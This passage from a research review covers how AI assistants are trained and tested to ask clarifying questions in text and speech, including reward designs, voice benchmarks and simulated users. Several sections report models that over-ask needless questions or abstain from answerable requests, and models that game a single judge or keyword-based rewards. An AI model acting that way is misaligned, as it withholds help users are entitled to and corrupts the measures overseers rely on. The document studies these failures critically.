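| Code (tests passed, %) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Maths (correct answers, %) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% over the best baseline, but the gains in points were only 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0. They also report that conversations became 46.3% more interactive, which is less impressive because the reward included a judge's rating of interactivity. On the document task, looking ahead worked better than rewarding the immediate reply, even when the rewards for the immediate reply included the same kinds of score.

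They then tested the assistants with 201 paid participants, who each used one of the three to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Users of CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied than users of the original model. They spent 10.4% less time than those users and 15.6% less than users of the model instructed to ask questions. One person complained that the instructed model "asked me the same questions over and over". CollabLLM had a milder version of this problem, and one user said it asked for information they had already given.

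This is good evidence that people can like an assistant that asks more, at least for writing. It's weaker evidence for the multi-turn reward itself, because the study didn't include a model trained on immediate rewards for comparison. Participants also had to talk to the assistant for at least eight turns, so the study couldn't show whether an assistant could have finished in fewer.

The training made CollabLLM ask more needless questions when requests were clear. After training on code, it was tested on questions about short texts, some ambiguous and some clear. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16.3% for the original model. But it answered only 72.3% of the clear ones directly, down from 90.4%, and asked needless questions about the rest. The training penalised length, but a short question hardly increases that penalty.

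### Rewarding the model for holding back

A model can also avoid answering too early by saying that it doesn't have enough information yet. Li and colleagues rewarded this directly, using maths and coding problems split into pieces. In most training conversations, the user eventually revealed every piece, and the model earned a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. In the rest, the conversation ended before the user had revealed every piece, and the model earned a reward of 1 for writing "Abstain".

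Long conversations rarely end in a correct answer early in training, so the model has little success to learn from. Li and colleagues therefore started with complete problems, then split them into two pieces, and added another piece, up to five, whenever the model's average reward reached 80% of its early level on complete problems. With this gradual build-up, Qwen3-1.7B kept 71.9% of the score it got with all the pieces in one message, compared with 63.2% without the build-up.

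For the larger Qwen3-8B, the full method raised the share of the score that the model kept from 62.6% to 75.1%. The share of incomplete conversations in which the model recognized that something was missing rose from 33.5% to 73.4%. The training used no database or actions tasks, but the model's score on split-up database requests still rose from 46.1 to 63.2, while its score on actions rose only from 48.5 to 52.3.

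The proportion of incomplete conversations in training matters a lot. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B, in percent:

| Training conversations that were incomplete | Score kept when the request is split | Recognized missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8 | 23.0 |
| 0 | 64.3 | 17.4 |
| 10 | 71.9 | 68.4 |
| 20 | 70.8 | 69.5 |
| 30 | 62.6 | 72.8 |
| 40 | 47.1 | 80.3 |
| 50 | 27.4 | 92.8 |

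At 50%, the model abstains from nearly everything, including requests it could have answered. Abstaining is easy to learn because the same word earns the reward every time. This model is the worst in the table, but a developer who looked only at the last column would choose it.

This reward also doesn't train the model to specify which detail it needs when it abstains. Abstaining alone works in Laban and Hayashi's test, where the user keeps supplying details anyway, but someone who sends the Sam request and gets back "I don't have enough information" is no better off.

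### Paying for the question itself

Some researchers reward good questions at the turn where the model asks them. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) built a benchmark for this, AskBench, in *When and What to Ask*. They took maths, medical, science and reasoning questions and had a language model remove important details and list what it had removed. In one case, the user asks for a diagnosis from a heart tracing but leaves out the patient's age, medical history and the details of the tracing. AskBench has 400 conversations of this kind and another 400 in which the user confidently states something false that the assistant must correct.

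A judge, the model Qwen3-30B, decides whether each message is a question or a final answer. It also plays the user, revealing only what the assistant asks for, and marks the result. In training, the same judge hands out these rewards:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers too early | −2.0 |
| Asks, but about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the missing details | 0.8 |
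| Asks about all of them | 1.0 |
| Gives a correct answer at the end | 1.0 |
| Gives a wrong answer at the end | −1.0 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on conversations with missing details raised its accuracy on such conversations from 33% to 62%. It obtained every missing detail before answering in 68% of cases, up from 21%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 57% accurate but obtained every detail only 12% of the time, so it must often have guessed correctly. GPT-4.1 did slightly worse than Gemini on both measures.

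On a separate set of tasks for agents, the trained model asked for clarification on about 94% of the vague requests, up from 65%. But it went straight ahead on only 62.5% of the clear ones, down from 100%. A second version, trained to correct false claims, went straight ahead on 50%. The clear-task figures are all multiples of one-eighth, which suggests there were only eight such tasks, so the exact size of the drop is unreliable. In 46% of the AskBench conversations about false claims, the second version also asked at least one more question after everything had been settled.

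The reward probably encouraged this. Every training conversation began with a request that was incomplete or contained something false, so the model had no practice at answering a clear request without questioning it. Zhao and colleagues describe the result as a cautious bias that developers can tune.

Using one judge for everything is another weakness, because a model can learn to produce what that judge scores highly. The second version scored 99.2% on ordinary medical exam questions, up from 65.3% before training and ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 94.3%. It's hard to believe that a small model gained so much medical knowledge from learning to correct users. Zhao and colleagues tested other judges, which mostly agreed on whether final answers were correct, but didn't test them on the rewards for individual questions.

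A model could satisfy other rewards even more easily without being useful. The judge in *SpeakRL* (2025) gives 1 for a high-quality clarifying question and 0 for a poor one or none, so on that part of the reward, a model that rightly asks nothing scores the same as one that asks badly. In *Clarify or Answer* (2026), which covers questions about images, part of the reward depends on keywords and sentence patterns. A question about cultural background meets the keyword condition if it contains a word such as "country", "law" or "where". A model could learn to include the right word without asking anything the user needs to answer.

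The reward in *Asking What Matters* (2026) is harder to satisfy this way. It applies to software requests and gives equal weight to four things: whether the request already answers the questions, whether they are specific to it, whether a user could answer them, and whether the missing information affects success on such tasks. The researchers measured that effect on success in advance, so the reward doesn't depend only on how a question sounds.

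### Habits learned from a simulated user

Training a model to ask clarifying questions requires someone to answer them. Paying people to do this millions of times would cost too much, so models practise on simulated users and can pick up habits that don't work with real people.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an agent that soon asked little except "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", because its cooperative simulated user answered by revealing the next part of its hidden goal. A real person would probably say no, since people often don't know what the agent is missing. The researchers switched to a stricter simulated user for training and kept the cooperative one for testing.

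*InfoPO* (2026) tests for a similar shortcut. It rewards a question according to how much the user's reply changes what the agent is likely to do next. A broad question can draw out a long reply that changes the agent's likely behaviour a lot without supplying anything the task needs. The paper therefore compares broad questions with requests for particular details, such as an order number, after matching them for length.

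Zhang and colleagues took a simpler precaution, using one simulated user in training and a different one in the test. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) instead had the same simulated user talk to the assistant and rate it. This worked about as well as a separate judge, with less than half the computation. But because one model supplies both the conversation and the reward, any quirk of that model affects the training more.

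A natural response is to train with more difficult users. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, tried this with agents handling shop orders and travel bookings. Each sentence in the simulated user's replies had a 20% or 40% chance of being replaced by a marker indicating that it was inaudible. The user didn't know that anything was missing. This is more like a bad phone line than a person forgetting to mention something, but the agent still has to notice the gap and ask.

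Training with inaudible users didn't help. When 40% of sentences were missing, the larger of two Qwen3.5 models completed 74.6% of the bookings after training with clear users and 74.8% after training with inaudible ones. On the shop orders, it completed 41.2% and 39.2%.

Asking more often didn't help either. When Bao and colleagues told the agents that the user's replies might be incomplete, the agents asked five times as often after a missing sentence, but success changed by less than two points. The agents seemed unable to tell what they lacked, and they listed as missing about half of the details they had already received. When the researchers replayed 150 conversations from the point where a detail had been lost, asking once at the right moment recovered far more than asking after every gap.

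Part of the difficulty lies in how the training gives out credit. The standard method, GRPO, runs the same task several times and rewards every turn of a run according to how the whole run ended. If a booking succeeds, a turn that asked for the missing date gets the same credit as a turn that pointlessly repeated a search. Bao and colleagues' alternative, STAGPO, has the agent write a private note before each action, recording what the task needs, what is missing and what it has tried. It then compares turns from different runs in which the notes show the same situation:

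- **Credit for a turn** = credit for the whole run + (how well this run ended − the average for runs that reached the same situation) / the spread of results on this task

After training with inaudible users, the smaller model completed 76.8% of the bookings with STAGPO and 72.0% with GRPO. The larger model completed 81.5% and 74.8%. STAGPO's gains over GRPO are promising but uncertain, because three runs of one GRPO set-up differed by as much as 6.1 points. That is more than the smaller model's gain of 4.8 points and nearly as much as the larger model's gain of 6.7.

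### Keeping the number of questions down

A model that learns to ask questions in tasks that need them can also start over-asking in conversations that don't. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the Beam model began asking unnecessary questions in other conversations after it was trained on customer-service and assistant tasks in which a simulated user held back information and the model had to ask for it.

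The developers responded by adding two penalties to the reward for helpfulness. One covers unnecessary content, including follow-up questions, and the other covers replies that hold back an answer, including those that clarify "instead of answering". They weighted each penalty by how often it agreed with human labels, and the questions became less frequent.

The fix makes sense for a chatbot that pesters people with questions, but it also brings back the pressure to answer immediately, which multi-turn rewards were meant to remove. A grader that treats clarifying questions as withholding an answer will judge "Write a poem about AI" correctly but misjudge the Sam request. A drop in the number of questions doesn't show whether the model has also stopped asking useful ones.

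Penalising each question is more selective than applying a general penalty. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), the assistant can ask a question, answer directly, or answer several possible meanings of the request at once, and its reward falls with each question it asks. Training thus teaches the model when to ask, because asking still pays off whenever a question adds more to the reward than the penalty takes away.

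## What changes when the conversation is spoken

A clarifying question that a user could read in a second and answer with one tap is more of a burden when the assistant asks it aloud. The user must listen to all of it and reply at the right moment, and the assistant may mishear the reply. A penalty per question that suits typed chat is therefore probably too low for speech. But the assistant also has more to be unsure about in speech, because it may have misheard the original request.

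### From slots to language models

Older voice assistants handled requests with a fixed pipeline. "Move my meeting with Sam to Thursday" would go through it like this:

1. Speech recognition turns the sound into text.
2. A classifier matches the text to one command on a fixed list. Developers call these commands intents, and here the match is "reschedule an event".
3. The software fills in the command's blanks, or slots. The person is Sam and the new day is Thursday.
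4. If a required slot is empty, the assistant asks a scripted question about it.
5. Once every required slot has a value, the software carries out the command.

This works well for a missing date. If the user says only "Move my meeting with Sam", the day slot is empty, so the assistant always asks, "To what day?" Because the reply should be a day, the assistant can recognize it more easily. The phone system in *EVI* (2022), which collects a caller's postcode, name and date of birth, has three prompts ready for each item. It asks for the postcode, asks again in different words, and then repeats what it heard before asking a third time.

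The full Sam request fills every required slot, so step 4 never produces a question. A rule turns "Thursday" into the coming Thursday. The calendar search then finds two meetings. If the designers planned for that case, the assistant asks which one. Otherwise, it may move the first meeting it finds. Even a scripted "Which one?" can fail if the user replies "the one about money" and the slot accepts only meeting titles.

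In 1996, long before smart speakers, *A Robust System for Natural Spoken Dialogue* observed that some form-filling systems could ask for missing items but gave little support for clarifications or corrections.

In the newer design, a language model runs the conversation and calls the device's functions. It can search the calendar, find both meetings and ask "The one-to-one or the budget review?" without anyone having scripted the question. It can also work out that "the one about money" means the budget review. The drawback is that the model can guess a missing detail instead of asking, whereas a pipeline has to stop when a slot is empty.

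OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes three voice systems that ChatGPT has used. The first chained together a speech recognizer, a language model and a speech synthesizer, which was slow and lost information between steps. The second, Advanced Voice Mode, handled sound within one model but still waited for silence before it replied. GPT-Live, released in July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. It passes harder work to a separate reasoning model and keeps talking while it waits.

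With this split, the reasoning model might find the two meetings with Sam while the voice model is still talking with the user. The voice model then has to ask the question and pass the answer back to the reasoning model. It also must not report the job as done in the meantime.

### Misheard requests and misheard replies

A clearly worded request can become ambiguous if the assistant doesn't hear it well. In a noisy kitchen, for example, the assistant may not be able to tell whether the user said "Thursday" or "Tuesday". If it asks, the user has to repeat a detail they already gave, which is more annoying than supplying one they left out, and the same noise may obscure their answer.

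The grading instructions in *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, hold these agents to a higher standard of disambiguation than text systems, because a voice agent can mishear the user. The agent is expected to check names, codes and numbers it could have misheard before it changes a record or does anything irreversible. For a simple lookup, it needn't ask unless the lookup fails.

The easiest repair is to ask about only the doubtful words. *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026) describes a system that estimates whether hearing each word again would improve the transcript. When it finds a noisy stretch, it asks the speaker to repeat just those words, and a language model fits them into the sentence. For the Sam request, it might ask, "Move your meeting with Sam to when?" People do the same when they can tell which word they missed.

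Asking about a word is much harder when it never reached the transcript. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to grade 141 attempts by a dialogue system to clear up recognition errors. About 60% were graded both natural and effective. The 11.3% with the lowest grade were mostly cases where the recognizer had dropped the words completely, so the system had no record of what it needed to ask about.

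An assistant can hear every word of a reply and still misunderstand it. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested four live voice systems, including GPT Realtime 2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, on calls where the tone mattered as much as the words. All four acted on the words and enrolled callers whose agreement was obviously sarcastic. If the assistant asks "The budget review?" and the user groans "Oh, sure, the budget review", a system like these would probably move the review.

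A rough calculation shows how much a noisy channel can matter. Suppose that each question about the Sam request costs 0.10 when spoken, instead of 0.05, and that the assistant mishears one reply in ten as the other option:

| Questions asked | Chance of being right | Cost | Value when spoken | Value when typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which Thursday? | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Both | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

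Asking both questions is still better, but in speech the second adds only 0.08, compared with 0.25 in text. Rewording the question can recover some of this loss. "Thursday the 10th?" gives the user two chances to notice a mistake, because someone who meant Tuesday of that week would expect the 8th.

### Knowing when the user has finished

In a spoken conversation, the assistant has to work out when the user has finished their turn, because the user doesn't press a key to end it as they would in a typed chat. Suppose the user says "Move my meeting with Sam to...", stops to think, and then adds "Thursday". If the assistant takes the pause for the end of the turn, it will reply to half a request. The request then arrives in pieces, with the assistant's early reply in between, and models do worse when that happens in text.

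Until recently, a small separate model called a turn detector decided when the user had finished speaking. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that the detector could cut the user off by guessing too soon or make the assistant feel sluggish by guessing too late. GPT-Live has no turn detector between the user and the voice model. But other parts of ChatGPT, such as the on-screen conversation, still need separate messages, so a server divides the overlapping speech into turns and keeps the newest message provisional until it is clear who is speaking.

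Full-Duplex-Bench is the most widely used test of these skills. Its first version has 727 short clips, according to *DiffuPlex* (2026), and covers four situations: the user pauses mid-sentence, finishes a turn, interrupts, or leaves room for a brief "mm-hmm" from the assistant. The main measure is how often the assistant takes the turn, which it should do when the user finishes or interrupts but not in the other two cases.

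Systems can be almost perfect at replying when the user has finished speaking but bad at waiting when the user has only paused. *D2* (2026) reports on a research model built from Qwen3-Omni that began speaking after 99–100% of finished turns, with a delay of about half a second, but waited during only 19–26% of pauses. Another model, BayLing-Duplex, waited during 72% of pauses, but it took more than five seconds to reply and missed 14% of finished turns.

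Commercial systems have made progress. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports a gain of 30 percentage points on Full-Duplex-Bench over GPT-Realtime-2.1. It also reports that at Speak, a language-tutoring company, interruptions of learners fell by almost 80% compared with earlier turn-based systems. These are a vendor's figures, but they concern the right problem, since people speaking a foreign language often pause to find a word.

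Assistants can also misread small noises from the user. A user who says "mm-hmm" while the assistant is reading out two meetings may mean "yes, that one" or just "go on". *TurnBench* (2026) compared 14 systems and found that they mistook other speech for an interruption most often in casual conversation, where such noises are common.

### Interruptions, delays and lists

A user can take in the four meanings of the Sam request at a glance when they appear as a short list on a screen. Reading the list aloud takes about eight seconds, and by the end the user may have forgotten how it began. It works better for the assistant to ask two short questions, or to offer its best guess and wait for a yes or no. A device with a screen can avoid the problem by showing the options. GPT-Live shows cards for things like weather and sports while it talks, though OpenAI doesn't mention using them for clarifying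 questions.

Users also interrupt lists. If someone says "that one" halfway through, the meaning depends on which option they had just heard. The assistant may already have generated the rest of the list, so it can't rely on its own text to tell what the user heard.

*Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five commercial voice agents keep their place when interrupted. In some conversations, a simulated user interrupted a five-item report to pause it or ask a question, and the agent then had to continue from where it had stopped. Four of the five agents left out at least 23% of the items on average. An agent could also lose its place in a list of options, and the user would then choose without having heard them all.

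In another part of the test, the user made five requests at once and then changed something while the agent was working, such as by adding or withdrawing a task. The agents had to report every result the user still wanted. The best completion rate was 55%. The exact figures are uncertain because each condition had only 20 cases. The test included the newest systems from OpenAI, Google and xAI, so outdated models don't explain the low rates.

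Delay makes every question more of a burden on the user. The assistant often discovers an ambiguity only after it has searched the calendar, so the user waits in silence, hears the question, and then waits again. To shorten the wait, OpenAI prepares the reasoning model as soon as a voice session starts. Uberti and Malkani say the company also adjusted how much the model reasons and how long its output can be. The pressure for speed may leave less time to consider whether a question is needed, although they don't report such an effect.

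### The same tasks in text and in speech

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests how much speech itself lowers an assistant's performance by using the same 278 customer-service tasks, taken from an existing text benchmark, in both text and speech. GPT-4.1 plays the caller, and a speech synthesizer gives it a voice. At the end of the call, software compares the company's records with the correct result. In the clean condition, the caller has an American accent and never interrupts, and there is no background noise. The realistic condition adds noise, other accents, interruptions and remarks the caller makes to people nearby.

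In text, GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks. Voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed 31%, 49% and 51% in the clean condition, and 26%, 35% and 38% in the realistic one. On the retail tasks, the researchers also added each difficulty separately, with these completion rates:

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| Noise added | 40% | 67% | 46% |
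| Accents added | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| Interruptions and side remarks added | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| Everything added | 30% | 45% | 39% |

Noise lowered scores the least on average. Accents lowered the score of xAI's agent by 18 points and barely affected Google's, but a speech synthesizer produced the accents, and they may not match those of real speakers.

Two raters also examined 91 failed calls. In 26 of them, the first serious error was the agent mishearing something, and in 29 it was faulty reasoning. Names and email addresses were the worst obstacle. Agents needed these details to confirm who was calling, but got them wrong even when the caller spelled them out. An agent could therefore ask a sensible clarifying question, such as how to spell a name, get a correct answer and still fail.

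The gap between 85% and 51% isn't due purely to speech. The tasks were the same, but the models were different, and GPT-5 could reason silently before each reply. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason that way, scored only 54% in text, almost the same as the best voice agent in clean conditions. A newer model's score also suggests that reasoning accounted for much of the gap. *𝜏-voice*, a later post by Sierra, the company behind the test, reports that xAI's first reasoning voice model reached 67% in April 2026, a gain of 29 points in about two months.

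The best score has kept rising. He and colleagues cite 84.7% for GPT-Live-1 on the English tasks of Sierra's voice leaderboard, about equal to the best text scores in Sierra's post. OpenAI says GPT-Live-1 took first place on the current version of the test with GPT-6 Astra as its reasoning model. Researchers would have to compare that score with Astra's text score to tell how much worse Astra does in speech than in text.

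*Talk2Agent* (2026) uses the same text agent with different voice interfaces, so researchers can compare what each interface loses from the spoken request. People read out spoken versions of 411 computer tasks, a voice interface turns their speech into text, and the agent attempts the tasks. But the speaker gives the whole request at once, so the test doesn't include a clarifying exchange.

### What the spoken tests measure

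*Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) recorded 47 people in 452 conversations of three to eight turns. Each model receives the same recorded conversation and writes only the last reply. The test covers four skills: remembering details, following standing instructions, staying consistent, and handling speakers' self-corrections, such as "Let's make it four yuccas, hmm no six". The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed 54.65% of the tasks. Models passed an average of only 18% of the self-correction tasks.

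These scores are low partly because the contributors tried to make GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro fail and ended the conversation once they had succeeded. A score of 50% here therefore doesn't mean that a model fails in half of all ordinary conversations. Unlike in the text results, performance showed no clear decline as the number of turns grew. Reviewers had checked that the assistant's earlier replies contained no mistakes, so the model had no bad guesses of its own to build on.

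Gosai and colleagues also replaced the human recordings with synthetic speech. Models that replied in text did 7.5% better in relative terms, and models that replied aloud did 2.5% worse. Tests with synthetic callers, including τ-Voice, may therefore be a little too easy for some systems. The researchers also gave models a transcript instead of the audio. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's score fell from 55.6% to 49.9% on ordinary tasks, but from 49.3% to 34.3% on tasks that involved interruptions or depended on tone or background noise.

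None of this measures how well a model clarifies what the user wants, because a model that writes only one final reply never gets an answer to a question it asks. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (2025) uses live conversations over several turns, with an automated examiner as the user, and some of its tasks involve corrections. *M3-DuplexBench* (2026) points out that different systems may end up with different conversations in this setup, which makes fine comparisons difficult.

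A few tests come closer to measuring how well an assistant works out what a user wants. According to *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026), the *Pardon?* benchmark checks whether an assistant asks for clarification when essential information is missing, but asking is a different outcome from completing the task. *τ-Elicitation* (2026) follows an exchange to its end. An agent calls someone back about a record with blank fields, asks for the values and submits them once. Some callers correct themselves midway, answer only part of the question or give the value for a different field. To pass, the agent must succeed in three sound environments.

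Together with SCB, the spoken version of the sharded test, these benchmarks cover the following:

| Test | What the assistant has to deal with | What the score covers |
|---|---|---|
| Full-Duplex-Bench, first version | Pauses, finished turns and interruptions in short clips | Turn-taking |
| Audio MultiChallenge | A finished conversation that needs one last reply | Recall, consistency and self-corrections |
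| Joi-Bench-Task | Interruptions and changed requests | Keeping track of tasks and of what the user has heard |
| τ-Voice | Customer-service calls | Correct final records, plus turn-taking |
| SCB | A request split over several spoken turns | Correct answers |
| τ-Elicitation | A record with blank fields | Collecting the right values |
| *Pardon?* | Missing essential information | Whether the assistant asks |

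Only *Pardon?* scores an agent's decision to ask a clarifying question. In τ-Elicitation, the agent already knows which fields are blank, so its task is much like slot filling. τ-Voice includes some retail tasks with ambiguous requests but doesn't score them separately, and its instructions tell agents when to ask for a spelling. Joi-Bench-Task measures how reliably its simulated user answers clarifying questions, but doesn't score whether agents ask the right ones. A voice agent could therefore do very well on most of these tests and still move the wrong meeting because it didn't ask which one the user meant.

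### The assistants people use in late 2026

ChatGPT has the best documented voice mode of the large consumer assistants. OpenAI says it now waits while the user thinks, stays quiet if asked to, and lets the user interrupt with a question. The launch announcement reports that in conversations of five to ten minutes, people strongly preferred it to Advanced Voice Mode for its turn-taking and flow. The announcement also gives results on science questions, web search and telecom support, but no figure for how often or how well the assistant asks clarifying questions.

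According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets Dec. 11 Cutoff for ChatGPT’s Advanced and Standard Voice* (2026), the older Advanced and Standard voice options will disappear from the settings on 11 December 2026, although Advanced will still handle video and screen sharing for now. GPT-Live couldn't use connected apps when it launched in July (Thurrott, 2026), so it couldn't have reached Sam's meetings through a connected calendar. By August, ChatGPT Voice could control the user's computer through the desktop app, which offers another way to reach a calendar.

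Alexa+ keeps the context of a conversation when the user changes devices, according to Amazon's *Alexa+ at your fingertips*. A user could start planning in a browser and continue on a kitchen speaker. This should help Alexa+ interpret short follow-ups such as "the budget one".

*生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a staged demonstration of Alexa+ in Japan in October. A presenter asked about weekends in July, and Alexa named two that were free and asked which one to use. The question was short and had only two options, which suits speech. The presenter then changed the subject to mountain climbing without choosing, and Alexa went along with it, so the two never settled on a weekend.

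Apple released its rebuilt Siri with iOS 27 in September. *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (Christoffel, 2026) reports on a reviewer who tried 125 requests. A list of things Siri can do doesn't establish how it responds when a request has two meanings.

τ-Voice and Joi-Bench-Task tested the Gemini Live models that Google offers to developers, so the results may not carry over to the Gemini Live mode in Google's phone app or to Gemini for Home, its assistant for speakers and displays. The GPT-Live results may not carry over to ChatGPT either, because He and colleagues connected GPT-Live to a reasoning model and tools that they chose themselves. Neither test included Alexa+ or Siri.

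## Simulated users and how they differ from real ones

A recorded conversation can't test the questions a new assistant asks, because the user's replies depend on what the original assistant asked. Suppose the original assistant asked "Which meeting?" and the user replied "the budget one". If a newer assistant asks "Which Thursday?" instead, the recorded reply doesn't answer its question. The recording can still test how well the newer assistant uses the answer to the original question.

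Tests therefore need someone or something to answer the assistant live, and most use a simulated user. Their results then depend on how closely that user resembles a person.

### Building a simulated user

Much of the research on this problem uses *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test built around customer service. An agent with access to a shop's or an airline's database serves a simulated customer while following the company's written policy. Software then gives the agent full marks if the database matches the one correct final state and the agent told the customer everything they needed to know, and zero otherwise.

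The customer is a language model with a written instruction that the agent never sees. In one instruction, the model plays Mei Davis, whose hidden intent is to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The instruction also includes a persona (Mei is in debt, sad and "very brief") and rules for the conversation. She must mention the return and the exchange together, and if the agent can do only one, she prefers whichever saves more money. At each turn the model reads the instruction and the conversation so far, but not the agent's database searches, and writes Mei's next message.

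Each instruction has to lead to a single outcome, or the software can't grade the result. If an instruction left out the payment method, the simulated customer might choose a gift card in one run and PayPal in the next. Yao and colleagues ran trial conversations and reworded each instruction until they found no ambiguity, so their simulated customers always know what they want. Real people often haven't decided, and a test like this can't measure how well an agent helps them decide.

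*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the simulated customer in its phone-support tasks a mock phone, and the customer can check its status bar or switch off airplane mode. When the agent asks whether the phone has a signal, the answer comes from the phone, so the model playing the customer has less room to make one up. Some customers also have a persona that makes them good or bad with technology.

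### Errors in playing the part

Suppose the hidden intent is to move the budget review with Sam to next Thursday, and the instruction doesn't mention the hour. A simulated user can spoil the test in several ways.

A simulated user might volunteer facts. If the assistant asks "Which meeting?" and the user replies, "The budget review, and I mean Thursday of next week," an assistant that would never have asked about the week gets it right anyway. The simulated user might also invent a preference. When the assistant asks what time would suit, the user says 3 pm, and the software marks the result wrong because its answer key has the old time. Or the simulated user might agree too readily. The assistant checks, "The one-to-one?", the user wrongly says "Yes, please", and the assistant fails because it asked.

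*ARGUS* (2026) includes a rubric for catching such errors. A simulated user fails if it invents facts, mixes up the details of two items, confirms something false or holds back information the agent asked for. If the instruction doesn't contain the answer, the simulated user should say it doesn't know.

Simulated users often made errors in early tests. *AURA* (2025) reports that the simulated user departed from its instructions in 11 of 50 τ-bench airline conversations, though this didn't always make the agent fail. Barres and colleagues found an error rate of 40% for τ-bench's retail tasks, with critical errors at 12%, and an error rate of 16% for their own phone-support tasks, with critical errors at 6%. More recent figures are lower. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), only 4 of the 194 conversations that annotators read contained an error that could have stopped a competent agent from succeeding.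 A clearer prompt can be enough to prevent errors, as in *BizAgentBench* (2026), where spelling out the order of the customer's actions cut violations of the test's rules from 4 in 50 tasks to none.

However, a simulated user can follow its instructions and stick to the facts in every message but still be much easier to help than a real person.

### 451 people against 31 simulators

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* by having 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 τ-bench tasks. Three separate groups of people covered the full set. The participants read the same kind of instruction as the models, talked to the same agent (GPT-5.2), and then filled in a survey.

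They combined the results into an index of faithfulness from 0 to 100:

- **Match on one behaviour** = 100 × 2 × (the smaller value) / (simulated value + human value)
- **Index** = the average of six scores: style, how the user gives information, clarification, reaction to errors, 100 × (1 − the error in the agent's success rate), and 100 × (1 − the error in the user's ratings)

For GPT-4o, four of the behaviours compare with people as follows. The last column applies the formula to the overall percentages:

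| Share of the user's messages that | People | GPT-4o | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| Contain a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| Switch to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the overall index, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing a user. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, and the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7. The index is a rough measure, since it relies on matching words and even counts dashes, but the conversations show the same differences.

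In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave both in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns and the person in eight. In another task, the agent had pulled up the wrong flight booking. The person repeated "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o apologized, said it wasn't sure which booking was right, and told the agent to add three bags to the one on the screen.

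Simulated customers like these make the agent's job easier. As the agent, GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people, but less often with the four models specially trained to imitate people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to those four models following instructions poorly, which is plausible because one of them sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

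The researchers tried to make GPT-5-mini act more like a person on 50 tasks by telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but the share of its messages that expressed uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people on the same tasks. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Ratings and rewards

GPT-5.1 also filled in the survey. Its ratings were higher than people's by 55% of the scale for how human the agent seemed, and by 18% for the agent's overall performance. It was slightly harsher than people on whether the agent had completed the task, although the paper's abstract describes simulated feedback as uniformly more positive.

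τ-bench's automatic score didn't track people's opinions either. Participants called the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that scored zero, and called it a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those with full marks. Their ratings of the agent's efficiency, its questions and the effort of answering them were almost the same whichever score the software gave.

When the software disagreed with a participant, the software may have been right. Participants didn't have the correct final state to check against, and someone who reads that an exchange has gone through may not notice that the agent chose the second-cheapest chair. τ-bench also has known errors in its tasks. But people's own opinions are the evidence for whether they found the agent's questions tiresome, and we can learn almost nothing about that from a high τ-bench score.

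### Users in four countries

All of those participants lived in the United States. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent.

An agent's measured success rate can depend on which model simulates the user. In one test on all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. That gap of about nine points is larger than many of the differences between agents that such tests report. The gap isn't always so large, and *BizAgentBench* found that its results changed little with the choice of simulator.

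Then they calculated how far the simulated results were from those of each group of people. They sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty, took the difference between the agent's success with people and with the simulator at each level, and averaged the differences. For participants aged 18 to 34, the results were:

| Participants | Agent's success with them | Average difference from the simulator |
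|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
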